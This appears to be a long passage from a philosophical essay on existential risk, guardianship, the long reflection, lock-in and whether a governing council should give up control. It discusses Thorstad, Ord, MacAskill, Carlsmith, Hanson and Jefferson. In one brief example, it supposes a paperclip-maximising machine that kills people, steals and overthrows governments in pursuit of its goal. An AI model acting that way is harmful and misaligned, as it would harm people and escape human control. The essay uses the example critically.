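*V* = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *v* is 1, this is the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to complete. With a 20% risk, the sum is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which comes to 4. (The average lifetime of 1/*h* centuries would be 5, because it includes the century in which the end comes.)

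Thorstad uses the model to argue against the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it also has awkward implications for guardians. If a guardian cut the risk to zero for *N* centuries and then left, and the risk went back to 20%, humanity would gain exactly *N* centuries. A council that kept its people perfectly safe for 1,000 years would therefore add only those 1,000 years to their future. Even a permanent guardian wouldn't necessarily secure a long future. If it cut the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, the expected future would grow from 4 centuries to 49. For humanity to expect another million years, the risk would have to fall to about 0.01% per century, a 2,000-fold reduction from 20%.

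The pessimist can therefore be right that guarding must never stop and still have no plan for a long future, because an ordinary level of vigilance fails fairly soon even if it is never relaxed.

To represent the time of perils, Thorstad lets the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then fall permanently to *r*ₗ. The expected value becomes

*V* = *v*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ](1 − *r*)/*r* + *v*(1 − *r*)ᴺ(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

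With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, this gives the following numbers of expected centuries.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, humanity has only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so the level of risk afterwards hardly matters. For humanity to last, the dangerous period has to end soon, and the risk after it has to be close to zero.

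### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting such a drop. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord thinks a civilisation can acquire virtues such as unity and patience even if its members don't change much. Thorstad complains that they give few details, and tries to supply some. Unity would make governments care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so for them the number of people at stake would grow at most twentyfold. That is a big improvement, but far too small to produce the drop required. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

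Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument, based on economics. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

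Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Most pessimists worry about engineered diseases and misaligned AI, which come from advances in technology, and safety research is technology too. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. The result also depends on societies dividing their resources optimally, but safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let the others pay for it.

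These objections weaken the arguments for a drop, but they aren't evidence that risk will stay high. In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he describes it as not well supported. The milder conclusion is better, because a species that faced a 20% risk every century could not have lasted the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has. If the risk is 20% now, it has risen, and whatever raised it might change again.

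Critics have also pointed out that a modest chance of safety is enough to make the expected future long. If humanity had a 1% chance of having already reached a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance of facing 20% per century forever, it could expect about 104 further centuries instead of 4. With even odds, it could expect about 5,000. This is a good answer for someone calculating the average value of the future, but it is much less useful to a council that wants to know whether it can leave, because with even odds there is still a 50% chance that the civilisation will be gone quite soon.

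Thorstad sets aside, as too complicated for a single paper, the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. This is close to what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend, so his doubts about wisdom and wealth don't count against their case. But if they are right, the danger passes because an entity is guarding against it.

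### Safeguards that work by themselves

The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a wider set of reasons, which Shulman gave in 2022, why the risk might fall nearly to zero within a few centuries. Some would reduce the need for a guardian, while others would mean appointing one.

| Reason for risk to fall | Would somebody have to stand guard? |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters | No, apart from ordinary upkeep |
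| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats | Partly, because somebody has to respond to what the detectors find |
| Technology protects neutral parties from nuclear winter | No |
| Local production lets an economy regrow after disruption | No |
| Space settlements survive local disasters | No |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Yes |
| AI police enforce treaties for billions of years | Yes |

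The safeguards that need no guarding mostly help people survive a disaster and do little to prevent one. If a neutral country lived through a nuclear winter, humanity would continue, but the council's peace would be over. The listed safeguards against deliberate attack and misaligned AI rely much more on detection and policing. This matters because pessimists such as Ord attribute most of the risk to engineered diseases and AI.

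Engineers have made aeroplanes and rockets far more reliable than their first attempts, so it might still seem absurd that people could face a one in five chance of extinction every century and never get much better at avoiding it. But airlines keep inspecting their aeroplanes, so the comparison is much better evidence that the risk can become low than that it would stay low without oversight.

Space settlement is the most promising safeguard that might need no guardian. If each of ten settlements had a 20% chance of failing in a given century, and the failures were independent, the chance that all ten would fail in the same century would be about one in 10 million. But the surviving settlements would have to resettle the places that failed. Otherwise, the last one would fail after about 14 centuries on average.

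Space settlements reduce the risk of extinction only if a disaster that destroys one is unlikely to destroy the others. Thorstad grants that they would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth couldn't get their pathogen to Mars. If there is even a 1% chance per century of a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, no number of settlements can bring the total risk per century below 1%, and the expected future is at most 99 centuries.

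Matthew Rendall's 2024 critique of Thorstad, listed in the EA Forum entry, is about space settlement. A defender of settlement could reasonably reply that colonists would live behind airlocks and monitor their air closely, so an ordinary epidemic would have trouble reaching them unnoticed, though a disease designed to spread silently might do so. Misaligned AI might also be a danger that humanity faces only once, if the first superintelligent system is benign and can stop any later one. Settlements could then deal with much of the remaining risk. But that reply depends on the benign system continuing to guard against later ones.

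More settlements can also make extinction more likely. They help if all of them have to fail before humanity dies out, but if one attacker anywhere can destroy them all, each new settlement is another possible source of attack. With 1,000 settlements, each with a 0.1% chance per century of producing such an attacker, the chance that at least one does so in a given century is about 63%.

Distance may be the best protection. Thorstad accepts that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere, if nothing can travel faster than light. He objects that humanity won't be so widely spread for many millennia, which is far too late if the dangerous period has to be short. But a civilisation that already has a good guardian can wait. The guardian could keep the peace until people had settled distant stars, and then leave. The safety of this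 plan depends on whether a determined attacker could still reach every settlement. Even if the settlements survived, they might well not remain at peace.

### Protecting only the next few generations

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that existential security is a delusion and that people should stop aiming for it. In the contributor's view, killing everyone takes less intelligence as technology improves, so vigilance has to increase at the same rate or humanity dies, and our descendants will never be able to relax. The contributor also thinks that nobody alive today can do anything specific to protect the 25th century, but that people can protect their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and train some of them to do the same.

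The proposal borrows from mathematical induction. To prove something about every whole number, a mathematician proves it for zero, then proves that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Likewise, if one generation is safe, and every safe generation leaves the next one safe and equipped with trained protectors, the 25th century will be safe even though nobody planned for it. The protectors would be volunteers who could leave, unlike the hereditary orders of science fiction.

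In mathematical induction, however, the step from one number to the next never fails. If each handover between generations has a 1% chance of failing, and a generation lasts thirty years, the chain will probably break within about 2,100 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, each handover could have only about a 1 in 48,000 chance of failing. The contributor admits that value drift makes induction hard to rely on, but considers it a better bet than trying to influence distant centuries directly.

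The overlap between generations is the scheme's best feature. If each generation protects the next three, older or younger protectors might make up for one careless generation. Suppose each generation fails 1% of the time and the chain breaks only when three fail in a row. If the failures were independent, the chance of three particular generations all failing would be one in a million, and the chain would have about a 97% chance of lasting a million years. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since careless protectors are likely to train careless successors.

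This gives the council an easier task than guaranteeing peace forever. The councillors could retire once they had trained their successors and had good reason to think that the next few generations would be safe. But neither they nor their successors could dissolve the council without replacing it.

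## The case for keeping the future open to correction

The machine guardian and the trained successors would both preserve a peace that the councillors consider good, but the councillors could be wrong. Suppose their civilisation depends on millions of digital workers, and everybody is sure that these workers feel nothing. If everybody is mistaken, the council has spent 1,000 years protecting a system of forced labour, and each new safeguard has made it harder to end. Some writers therefore think a civilisation should secure its ability to notice and correct mistakes, and make as little else permanent as possible.

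MacAskill argues from the history of morality that the future should stay open to correction. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet thought slavery was justified because some people couldn't live well without it. If someone that careful could be so wrong, people today are probably making comparable mistakes. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the same point to space, arguing that past societies would have done terrible things if they had settled the stars without thinking carefully first.

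Thinking for a long time would also take up only a small part of the future, given how long it might last. MacAskill compares this to the time a person spends choosing a career. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour working life.

### Proposals for staying open

Ord's strategy for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then works out what it wants, and only then sets about achieving its potential. Ord calls the second phase the long reflection and guesses that it might take centuries or more. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

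Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. Ord compares this period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries. People would hold back only from bold and possibly irreversible actions, and only until they were confident enough about the broad direction. Ord's examples of such actions include genetically improving human biology, as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (2021) in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*.

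MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. Wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war would help a society reach almost any good future. He would add conditions that help it choose a direction, such as debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, but there may be others that don't require such a long wait.

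MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. One is designing an ideal society, which he thinks people have always done badly. The other is solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. A commenter on *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, the forum version of the essay, asked when MacAskill's advice would differ from the one-at-a-time approach. The two might differ if a machine offered to cure every disease next year in exchange for permanent control of medicine. Someone solving the most urgent problem might accept, while someone aiming for viatopia would hold out for a machine that people could later switch off.

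The same commenter suggested that well-regulated markets might be a viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. But an open-ended process can still lead to a bad future. The reply to the commenter was that an economically efficient outcome can be wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion, so a lot would depend on redistribution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour an institution that accepts change only through endorsed channels. It would use some of the same machinery that would be used to lock in particular values. The council's machine could store the rules for holding a vote and protect whatever laws the voters passed until they voted again.

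These proposals differ over whether the openness ever ends. Ord expects humanity to reach enough agreement to act on it, and MacAskill calls viatopia a waystation. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed viatopia "all the way down", in which society only ever gives provisional answers, because an apparently excellent final vision might be a narrow one. The council's successors would guard the reflection until it finished under Ord's plan, whereas the reader's proposal would require somebody to guard it for ever.

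### What has to stay fixed

If people can choose anything, they can choose to install a tyrant or to die out, and then nobody can choose anything afterwards. Ord considers a principle of minimising lock-in, and notes that one might conclude this principle is the only thing humanity should lock in. He thinks requiring a delay or a large supermajority would probably work better than an absolute ban. Such requirements would prevent humanity from going extinct by accident, for example, while allowing for the unlikely discovery that extinction would be for the best. He would likewise make the commitment to avoid existential catastrophe very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn.

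There is no agreed list of what has to stay fixed, but the aim of keeping the future open to correction suggests a short one. To notice a mistake, people have to be alive and free to investigate and publish, including about their guardian. To repair it, they need a way of making decisions that the powerful have to obey. And nobody can be allowed to gain enough power to abolish either of these. Other things, such as laws, borders and religions, could change.

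Even this list isn't neutral, since it rules out any creed whose followers want to silence its critics. Its items can also conflict with each other. In Bostrom's example of a blogger who explains how to misuse a new biological result, freedom to publish threatens the survival that makes correction possible.

Ord worries that a single world state guarding the minimum could lock in bad values. He guesses that the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future, would work better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest armed AI enforcers, which parties who disagree would design together to represent a compromise. These would be much like MacAskill and Moorhouse's treaty bots.

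MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments while people make the judgements, and perhaps hand decisions over to AI gradually over a very long time. Under this arrangement, AI would help keep moral debate open.

### A permanent ban on permanent rule

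Suppose the council, before leaving, forbids any person, party or machine from ever holding power that others can't take away. If the council stays to enforce the ban, it breaks its own rule. If the citizens enforce it by voting, a popular leader can ask them to repeal it. If a machine enforces it, the machine must be able to defeat any ruler who refuses to leave, which puts it in the best position to rule permanently.

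The council could reduce the problem by giving the machine very narrow powers. It could remove anyone who stayed in office past the end of a term, but it couldn't choose the successor, raise taxes or pass laws. People could then change nearly everything about how they lived. But the machine would still have to decide hard cases, such as a family whose members take turns in office, or a set of AI advisers whom no government dares to contradict. Over a million years, those decisions could give the machine a large role in governing.

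Ord's preference for delay suggests letting people repeal the ban slowly. Suppose repeal takes two votes, fifty years apart, and the votes are independent. If repeal would be a mistake and each vote has a 10% chance of passing it anyway, the chance that both do is 1%. If repeal would be wise and each vote has a 90% chance of passing it, the chance that both do is 81%. The second vote therefore prevents nine-tenths of the mistaken repeals that a single vote would allow, but it also blocks a tenth of the wise ones and delays the rest by fifty years.

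The votes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because whoever won the first would have fifty years to rewrite the schoolbooks. The guardian would have to protect public debate in the years between the votes as well as count them, so its job would soon stop being narrow.

### People who won't wait

Hanson thinks the long reflection would require a much more powerful guardian than its supporters admit. Within a few decades, many small, reversible choices can add up to a change that is enormously difficult to undo, as plausibly happened when whole cities were reorganised around the car. He argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and that this would deserve the name "world government". People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If any small group could veto ending the reflection, it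 might continue for ever, which would itself be a form of lock-in.

In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter argued that the reflection could allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it kept a core of truth-seeking and forbade changes that are irreversible even in principle. Someone replied that if we ignore how much effort a reversal takes, it isn't clear that anything except total extinction is irreversible. A ban on changes that are irreversible in principle would therefore forbid almost nothing, and extending it to changes that are merely hard to reverse would forbid much of normal life.

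Hanson's objection seems decisive against freezing society in general. It is much weaker against a short list of forbidden acts, such as building certain weapons or seizing permanent power. But a short list would allow the slow changes he describes, and one of those might destroy people's ability to correct anything.

Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* focuses on incentives. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains a great prize, it may be selfishly rational to leave the reflection early, and the more likely others are to leave, the less anyone gains by waiting. Suppose 1,000 groups could each end the reflection by leaving, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. The reflection then has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

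Stocker concludes that holding everybody back would take authoritarian institutions. Humanity would have to create them before it started reflecting, even though whether to create them is the kind of question the reflection is meant to answer. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry also objects that reducing existential risk and preserving moral options conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may make no sense. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that a veto on interstellar settlement would presumably limit resources eventually.

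A shorter reflection would be easier to enforce, and Stocker considers whether computers could finish it quickly. On the figures he uses, all human thought to date amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second, so it could match that total in a millionth of a second. He isn't convinced that this solves the problem, because people could still make irreversible mistakes while building the computer. He also doubts that moral philosophy is mostly computation, since great works seem to draw some of their strength from the time and place in which they were made.

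MacAskill also mentions the option of dividing the universe equally and letting people trade. Ten trillion galaxies divided among 10 billion people would be 1,000 galaxies each. Nobody would have to wait for everyone else to agree. He thinks the outcome would be pretty good, but worries that many people would miss the right answer if there is one. Others might then be unable to correct their mistakes.

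### Whether anyone could arrange it

Some critics doubt that anyone could steer civilisation like this. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article expects humanity, if it survives, to "bumble along as it always has", and thinks grand plans to redesign it are unlikely to work and incredibly dangerous if they do. Another doubts that people could fund Alzheimer's research while maintaining a thousand-year ban on everything that extends life past 120. A third says society will probably have decided what to do about AGI within a century or two, so a reflection lasting many centuries might finish too late to matter.

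The reply to the first participant was that humanity won't muddle through by default. Without some plan, it may well die out or end up in a dystopia, so even people who want to keep muddling through need a plan for doing so.

These doubts count heavily against a plan that needs the whole species to act patiently and in unison for 10,000 years. They count less against modest arrangements, such as courts that can remove officials and constitutions that people can amend, because people have already built those. A different problem is that the council, which starts with the power to overrule any city, may overestimate how well it can specify the way people will correct themselves after it is gone.

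Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer for the reflection to find. He cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine values can be incompatible, and he argues that classical and Christian ideals have stayed irreconcilable for two thousand years. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the whole world will converge. MacAskill allows for it by suggesting that different parts of civilisation could pursue different values. People can also correct mistakes without agreeing on an ideal, since they could oppose slavery together and still disagree about nearly everything else.

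### Correction may fail when people need it most

A more damaging objection comes from the debate about human extinction. Some people argue that humanity should survive for now even if its future might be bad, because later generations will know more and can always choose to end civilisation. The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that people in a terrible future probably won't be able or motivated to do so. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. Lukas Gloor adds that if wise and modest altruists control the future, they have already averted most of the bad outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that if people settle space too early, the distances between civilisations could make it much harder for them to coordinate.

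The same is true of the council's peace. Suppose it has a 60% chance of developing well, a 30% chance of going wrong by accident, and a 10% chance of falling to a tyrant. Suppose also that people could correct a serious mistake with probability 95% in the first case, 50% in the second, and 1% in the third. The overall chance of correction would be about 72%, which sounds fairly reassuring even though people living under the tyrant would have only a 1% chance.

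One commenter complained that the post's title misleadingly suggests that keeping options open never works, when the post actually disputes the idea that survival alone keeps them open. The complaint seems right. If tyrants take away the power to correct mistakes, a civilisation has a reason to protect that power before any tyrant appears, as the ban on permanent rule tries to do. Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later generations will know more. But correction is much better at stopping a gradual decline than at ending an established tyranny, so the council shouldn't rely on it to protect against the worst futures.

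A free and thoughtful society could also make terrible choices. Another commenter observes that many people value retribution or want to punish outsiders, and might still want this after long reflection. He imagines "paperclip maximizers", hypothetical machines whose only goal is to make paperclips, reflecting on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, a kind of thoughtfulness that wouldn't reassure anyone else.

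MacAskill hopes that greater knowledge and empathy would improve people's judgement. The council could try to guarantee this improvement by fixing the right values in advance, but it would then lose the openness it wanted. Keeping the future open is therefore a bet that free discussion will correct more moral mistakes than it creates.

### A society that could change but won't

Two societies could both forbid war, each with a 99.9% chance of still forbidding it in a million years. In one, people have debated the ban for centuries, vote freely on it every generation, and always keep it. In the other, the founders' machines block every attempt at repeal. Anyone who cares only about whether the ban lasts has no reason to prefer either society.

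Suppose two societies ban war, but only the first can change its law. If the ban turns out to be a mistake, perhaps because it forbids rescuing millions of people from a torturer, the first society can listen to the case for a rescue and change the law. If the ban is right and somebody invents a persuasive but bad argument for war, the second society is safer. The choice between them depends on whether the founders or their descendants are more likely to be wrong.

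In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a society can still change its values or has locked them in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a society that settles its values gradually may never pass a sharp point at which lock-in happens. Officials who have never had to carry out a repeal might not know how, and citizens might find the idea unthinkable. A society that wants to remain able to change could amend something minor now and then to check that the procedure still works.

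Trust in Baier's sense depends on good will and leaves room for judgement. People who could start a war, but refuse because they care about the victims, can deserve that trust. If a machine makes war impossible, outsiders can rely on its restraints but cannot trust them in this sense. They might still stop questioning the restraints, as Nguyen's climber stops questioning her rope.

If the council wants to know whether the ban will survive, good evidence about machinery can be as useful as good evidence about people. The difference between the societies matters when the council wants to know whether the society will stay good. For the closed society, it has only the founders' judgement, fixed on the day they left. For the open one, it has some further evidence, because the people there have heard the best arguments against the ban and kept it. That evidence would be much weaker if they were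 free to change the ban but had never seriously questioned it.

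## The case for giving up control

A council that wants its people to be free to correct their mistakes still has to protect the means of correction, so it keeps some control over what happens after it leaves. Some writers object to that control itself. A councillor who agrees with them might say "this future isn't ours to keep", and she could mean any of three things:

- The future will go well without the council.
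- The future may go badly, but the council has no right to direct it.
- The council should share power with people who want different things, even at some risk.

A councillor might vote to step down because she expects the future to go well, because she thinks she has no right to rule, or because she thinks she ought to share power. Only the first reason requires her trust in the future to be justified, since she could hold either of the others while expecting trouble. These reasons are easy to confuse because all of them lead the council to step down.

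### How mistrust becomes a wish to control everything

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces the wish for control to an attitude he calls "deep atheism". A deep atheist thinks, like any atheist, that no good God made the world, but also mistrusts nature in general, including intelligence. The essay is part of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, which responds mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the fear that AI will destroy humanity.

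If no good God made the world, there is no reason to assume that whatever exists is good. For someone with demanding values, good things are also rare arrangements of matter, like sandcastles. Shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle, and most of the results will be worthless rather than bad. Intelligence doesn't help, because on this view it only tells an agent how to get what it wants. A chess program can improve forever without acquiring the goal of helping the poor. Competition doesn't help either, because it rewards power. The remaining option is for somebody with the right values to steer. Yudkowsky writes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in his essay on competitive traps, where he wants to install "a Gardener over the entire universe".

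The mistrust extends beyond nature and machines to other people. Carlsmith attributes this to the fragility of value, the idea that two sets of values may recommend much the same thing when options are limited but very different things when pursued with enormous power. Suppose two councillors both want people to be happy, but the first cares only about how pleasant their lives feel, while the second also wants them to achieve something. Both would use a city's budget to build hospitals. But if the first could rearrange every atom in the galaxy, they would fill it with minds in idle, permanent bliss, which the second would consider a waste of the galaxy.

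Carlsmith presents this as an intuition and doesn't claim a tight argument for it. But if it is right, the reasoning against trusting a paperclip-making machine with the future may also apply to your mother or your best friend, whose ideal universe could be worth nothing to you. It could even apply to your later self, because a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change your values slightly. A councillor who took all this seriously would have to seize control of the galaxy immediately, before their own values changed.

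One reader of the essays distrusted even their present self with power, because power corrupts and they could imagine making moral progress only by arguing with people of roughly equal power. If that's right, the argument for taking control fails on its own terms, because it requires a trustworthy ruler and there are no candidates.

### Mistrust without the urge to rule

Carlsmith warns against concluding that this outlook is false just because its implications are alarming, since people can use a true claim to justify frightening behaviour. He looks for its mistakes elsewhere.

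As Carlsmith points out, a clear-headed person who refuses to believe things on faith can still trust whatever has earned trust. Checking also takes effort, so it matters whether the checker is likely to improve on the answer she checks. Every parent is fallible, but a child who overrules her parents about everything will usually do worse. The cities could clearly make a terrible mistake without the council, but it is harder for the councillors to judge whether the cities are more likely to make one than the council is.

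How much control someone needs over the future also depends on what they want. Someone who wanted only an absence of suffering would find an unguided universe much more promising, because most arrangements of matter don't suffer. A council that wants only an end to war has less to control than one that wants a particular kind of flourishing. As Carlsmith observes, agents who benefit less and less from each extra resource have much less reason to fight for all of them.

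A more serious mistake is to judge everything by the outcome. A machine with the goal of filling the world with paperclips might kill people, steal and overthrow governments, and Carlsmith thinks those acts are wrong whatever the machine's goal. A council that did the same to bring about a perfect peace would be acting like the machine, though with better intentions. People have a long tradition of living beside others whose values they don't share. If your neighbour spends every evening listening to noise music in his garden, you may be sure he would enjoy another hobby more, but he is entitled to use his garden that way as long as he doesn't do something like torture people in it.

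Control also affects the people who exercise it. Yudkowsky's fictional heroes can never hand final responsibility to anybody else, and Carlsmith finds something "grinding and relentless and tiring" in their vigilance. When he talks to people who aren't worried about AI, he sometimes feels a tension lift that he hadn't known was there. He also thinks there can be joy in meeting something you don't control. Councillors who have spent their lives inspecting laboratories may come to dread new inventions. That is a good reason to want to leave, but it isn't evidence that the inventions are safe.

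Carlsmith wants people to keep some control. His series opens with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to be gentle with grizzly bears and was eaten by one. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to get rid of it. In the final essay, Carlsmith is still sympathetic to the view that neither nature nor intelligence "can be counted on to end up good". But he separates trust from love, loyalty and forgiveness. You can love a five-year-old without letting him manage your money. Likewise, the councillors could hand the world to their descendants out of love or respect, even if they thought the peace had only an even chance of surviving.

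His essays therefore make a much stronger case for sharing power than for expecting things to go well. They also give little guidance on how to share it. A council that agreed with them completely still wouldn't know which of its powers to give up first, and he admits that he leaves many of the hardest questions open.

### What would justify expecting things to go well

An unguided future might deserve trust if moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them. Our descendants and their machines might then come to agree about ethics as they would about mathematics. Carlsmith points out that they would also have to act on what they discovered. People sometimes keep their money even after accepting an argument that they should give it away.

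He doubts that such truths exist, but he is less sure than some deep atheists and wants humanity to be able to respond if the truths do exist. That is a reason to stay open to them, but not nearly enough reason to expect that nobody will need to intervene. Even a civilisation that was certain to find the truth if it survived long enough could destroy itself first.

### Living among people with other values

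One commenter on the series also tested the mistrust against population growth. If it is bad for you when the world fills up with agents who don't share your values, the commenter argued, then growth from 800 million people to 8 billion should be bad for you too, since it cuts your share of the world's power by nine-tenths. Yet the commenter doubted that the emptier world would be better, even from a selfish point of view, because more people bring more invention and trade. If your share falls tenfold while the world's output grows twentyfold, you can command twice as much as before.

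Another commenter replied that ordinary neighbours are a poor test because, whatever else they disagree about, practically all of them want to keep oxygen in the atmosphere, and most care at least a little about other people. Growth would be a disaster if the newcomers were all willing to cheat and kill whenever they could get away with it. Babies also don't get almost unlimited power, and the worry about fragile values was mainly about what someone would do with it.

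Both commenters seem right. The population argument shows that a general mistrust of everyone who is different is unjustified, but it gives no reason to trust a single successor who inherits all the council's powers. In another example from the discussion, everybody wants tasty food and nobody cares whether anyone else starves, yet they could still agree to build a machine that fed them all. Each person's values have to be included in the arrangement but don't have to control it. That is a reason for the council to spread its powers among many people, so that no single heir can leave the others out.

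### Descendants who think differently

Robin Hanson, the critic of the long reflection, also argues that people have always had descendants with strange values. He says values have changed dramatically over history, mostly through competition, chance and new technology and little through careful reasoning, and would keep changing without AI. Preventing this would require controlling how people form their values, everywhere and indefinitely, which he compares to brainwashing and lobotomy. He asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force us to be more like them.

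Carlsmith takes this discomfort seriously, but elsewhere in the series he answers Hanson that our gladness proves very little. Almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we carelessly created a civilisation devoted to causing as much suffering as possible, its members would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood how we came to think as we do. Perhaps Aristotle would be persuaded by the case against slavery. In that case, our freedom to change served his own deeper values, but reason would deserve some of the credit for the change, and Hanson says it mostly doesn't. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing us out, their experience looks more like a warning.

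Hanson gives good reasons to think that a council couldn't keep values fixed without extreme measures, but much weaker reasons to think that the new values would be good. The fact that it's normal for values to change doesn't show that the changes are good, since for most of history it was also normal for perhaps half of all children to die before growing up. However, the council doesn't need to keep most values fixed, because the councillors' descendants could reject all their beliefs about art, marriage and God without going to war.

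C. S. Lewis described a darker version of Hanson's worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagined a generation with enough scientific knowledge to choose the values of everyone born after it. Later people might own wonderful machines, but they would live under "the dead hand of the great planners and conditioners". Lewis compared good teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, because they pass on a standard they have to obey themselves. The planners stand outside every standard and choose one for other people, so he compared them to poultry-keepers who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

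Carlsmith replies that influencing later people needn't be tyranny. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it towards one that will create Bob, who loves joy. Bob isn't your slave, because nobody is coercing him and he acts for his own reasons, even if you predicted what he would do. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain would be quite different. Parents also can't avoid influence by consulting their child, because a very young child doesn't yet have settled values.

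The example of Bob is persuasive, but it may justify too much, because MacAskill's dictator, who designs citizens to approve of him, could defend himself in the same way. Carlsmith accepts that the distinction between creating a person and altering one doesn't settle every question about tyranny. The dictator's plan seems wrong largely because one man decides for everybody and leaves nobody able to undo his decision. A council that teaches children to hate war, while letting them hear other views, isn't doing that. If the council refused to teach them anything, somebody else would choose what they were taught.

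### Whether the dead may bind the living

Politicians argued about this long before people worried about machines. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", usufruct being a right to use something without damaging it. He thought the dead had no rights over it. He used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that long. He didn't think a power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could stop a majority from using it.

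Under Jefferson's rule, the council's 1,000-year peace would have needed renewing 52 times. If each renewal had a 99% chance of passing, the peace would have had about a 59% chance of surviving them all. At 95% per renewal, that chance would have fallen to about 7%.

Madison replied in February 1790 that regular expiry would be dangerous. As the date approached, property that depended on the old laws would lose its value, and factions would fight over the new ones. A government that people kept remaking would also lose the respect that comes with age. He also objected on principle that people who benefit from improvements left by the dead take on some of the obligations, so a generation that borrows to repel an invader can fairly leave its children part of the debt. Madison thought that if people could revoke a law and didn't, they had tacitly agreed to it.

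Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), rejected the idea that each generation owns the world separately. He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, and thought the living had no right to waste what they had inherited. He also cited the English Parliament of a century earlier, which had promised loyalty to the crown on behalf of its descendants for ever. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that "governing beyond the grave" was the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. But Paine, like Madison, thought an old law could remain in force by consent if the living could repeal it and chose not to.

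That seems a better rule than automatic expiry, provided that people really can repeal the law. It would let the council leave laws behind, but not a machine that blocked every attempt to change them. It also counts against the way the councillors have in mind to stand down. If they dissolve the council so thoroughly that nobody can call it back, they are deciding for every later generation that there will be no council, which is also governing beyond the grave. Anyone who cares about the rights of the living should want the councillors to hand over their powers and let the living decide whether to keep those powers.

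### Successors who abolish the peace

Suppose the council hands its powers to an elected assembly. Eighty years later, after a fair debate, the assembly votes to let the cities fight wars and enslave their prisoners.

A councillor who predicted that the future would go well was wrong. She could reply that whatever free people choose is good, but then nothing the assembly did could have counted against her prediction, and the council learned nothing from it. Or she could say that the cities will recognize their mistake in a century or two. They might, but that would do little for the prisoners, and she would need evidence for it.

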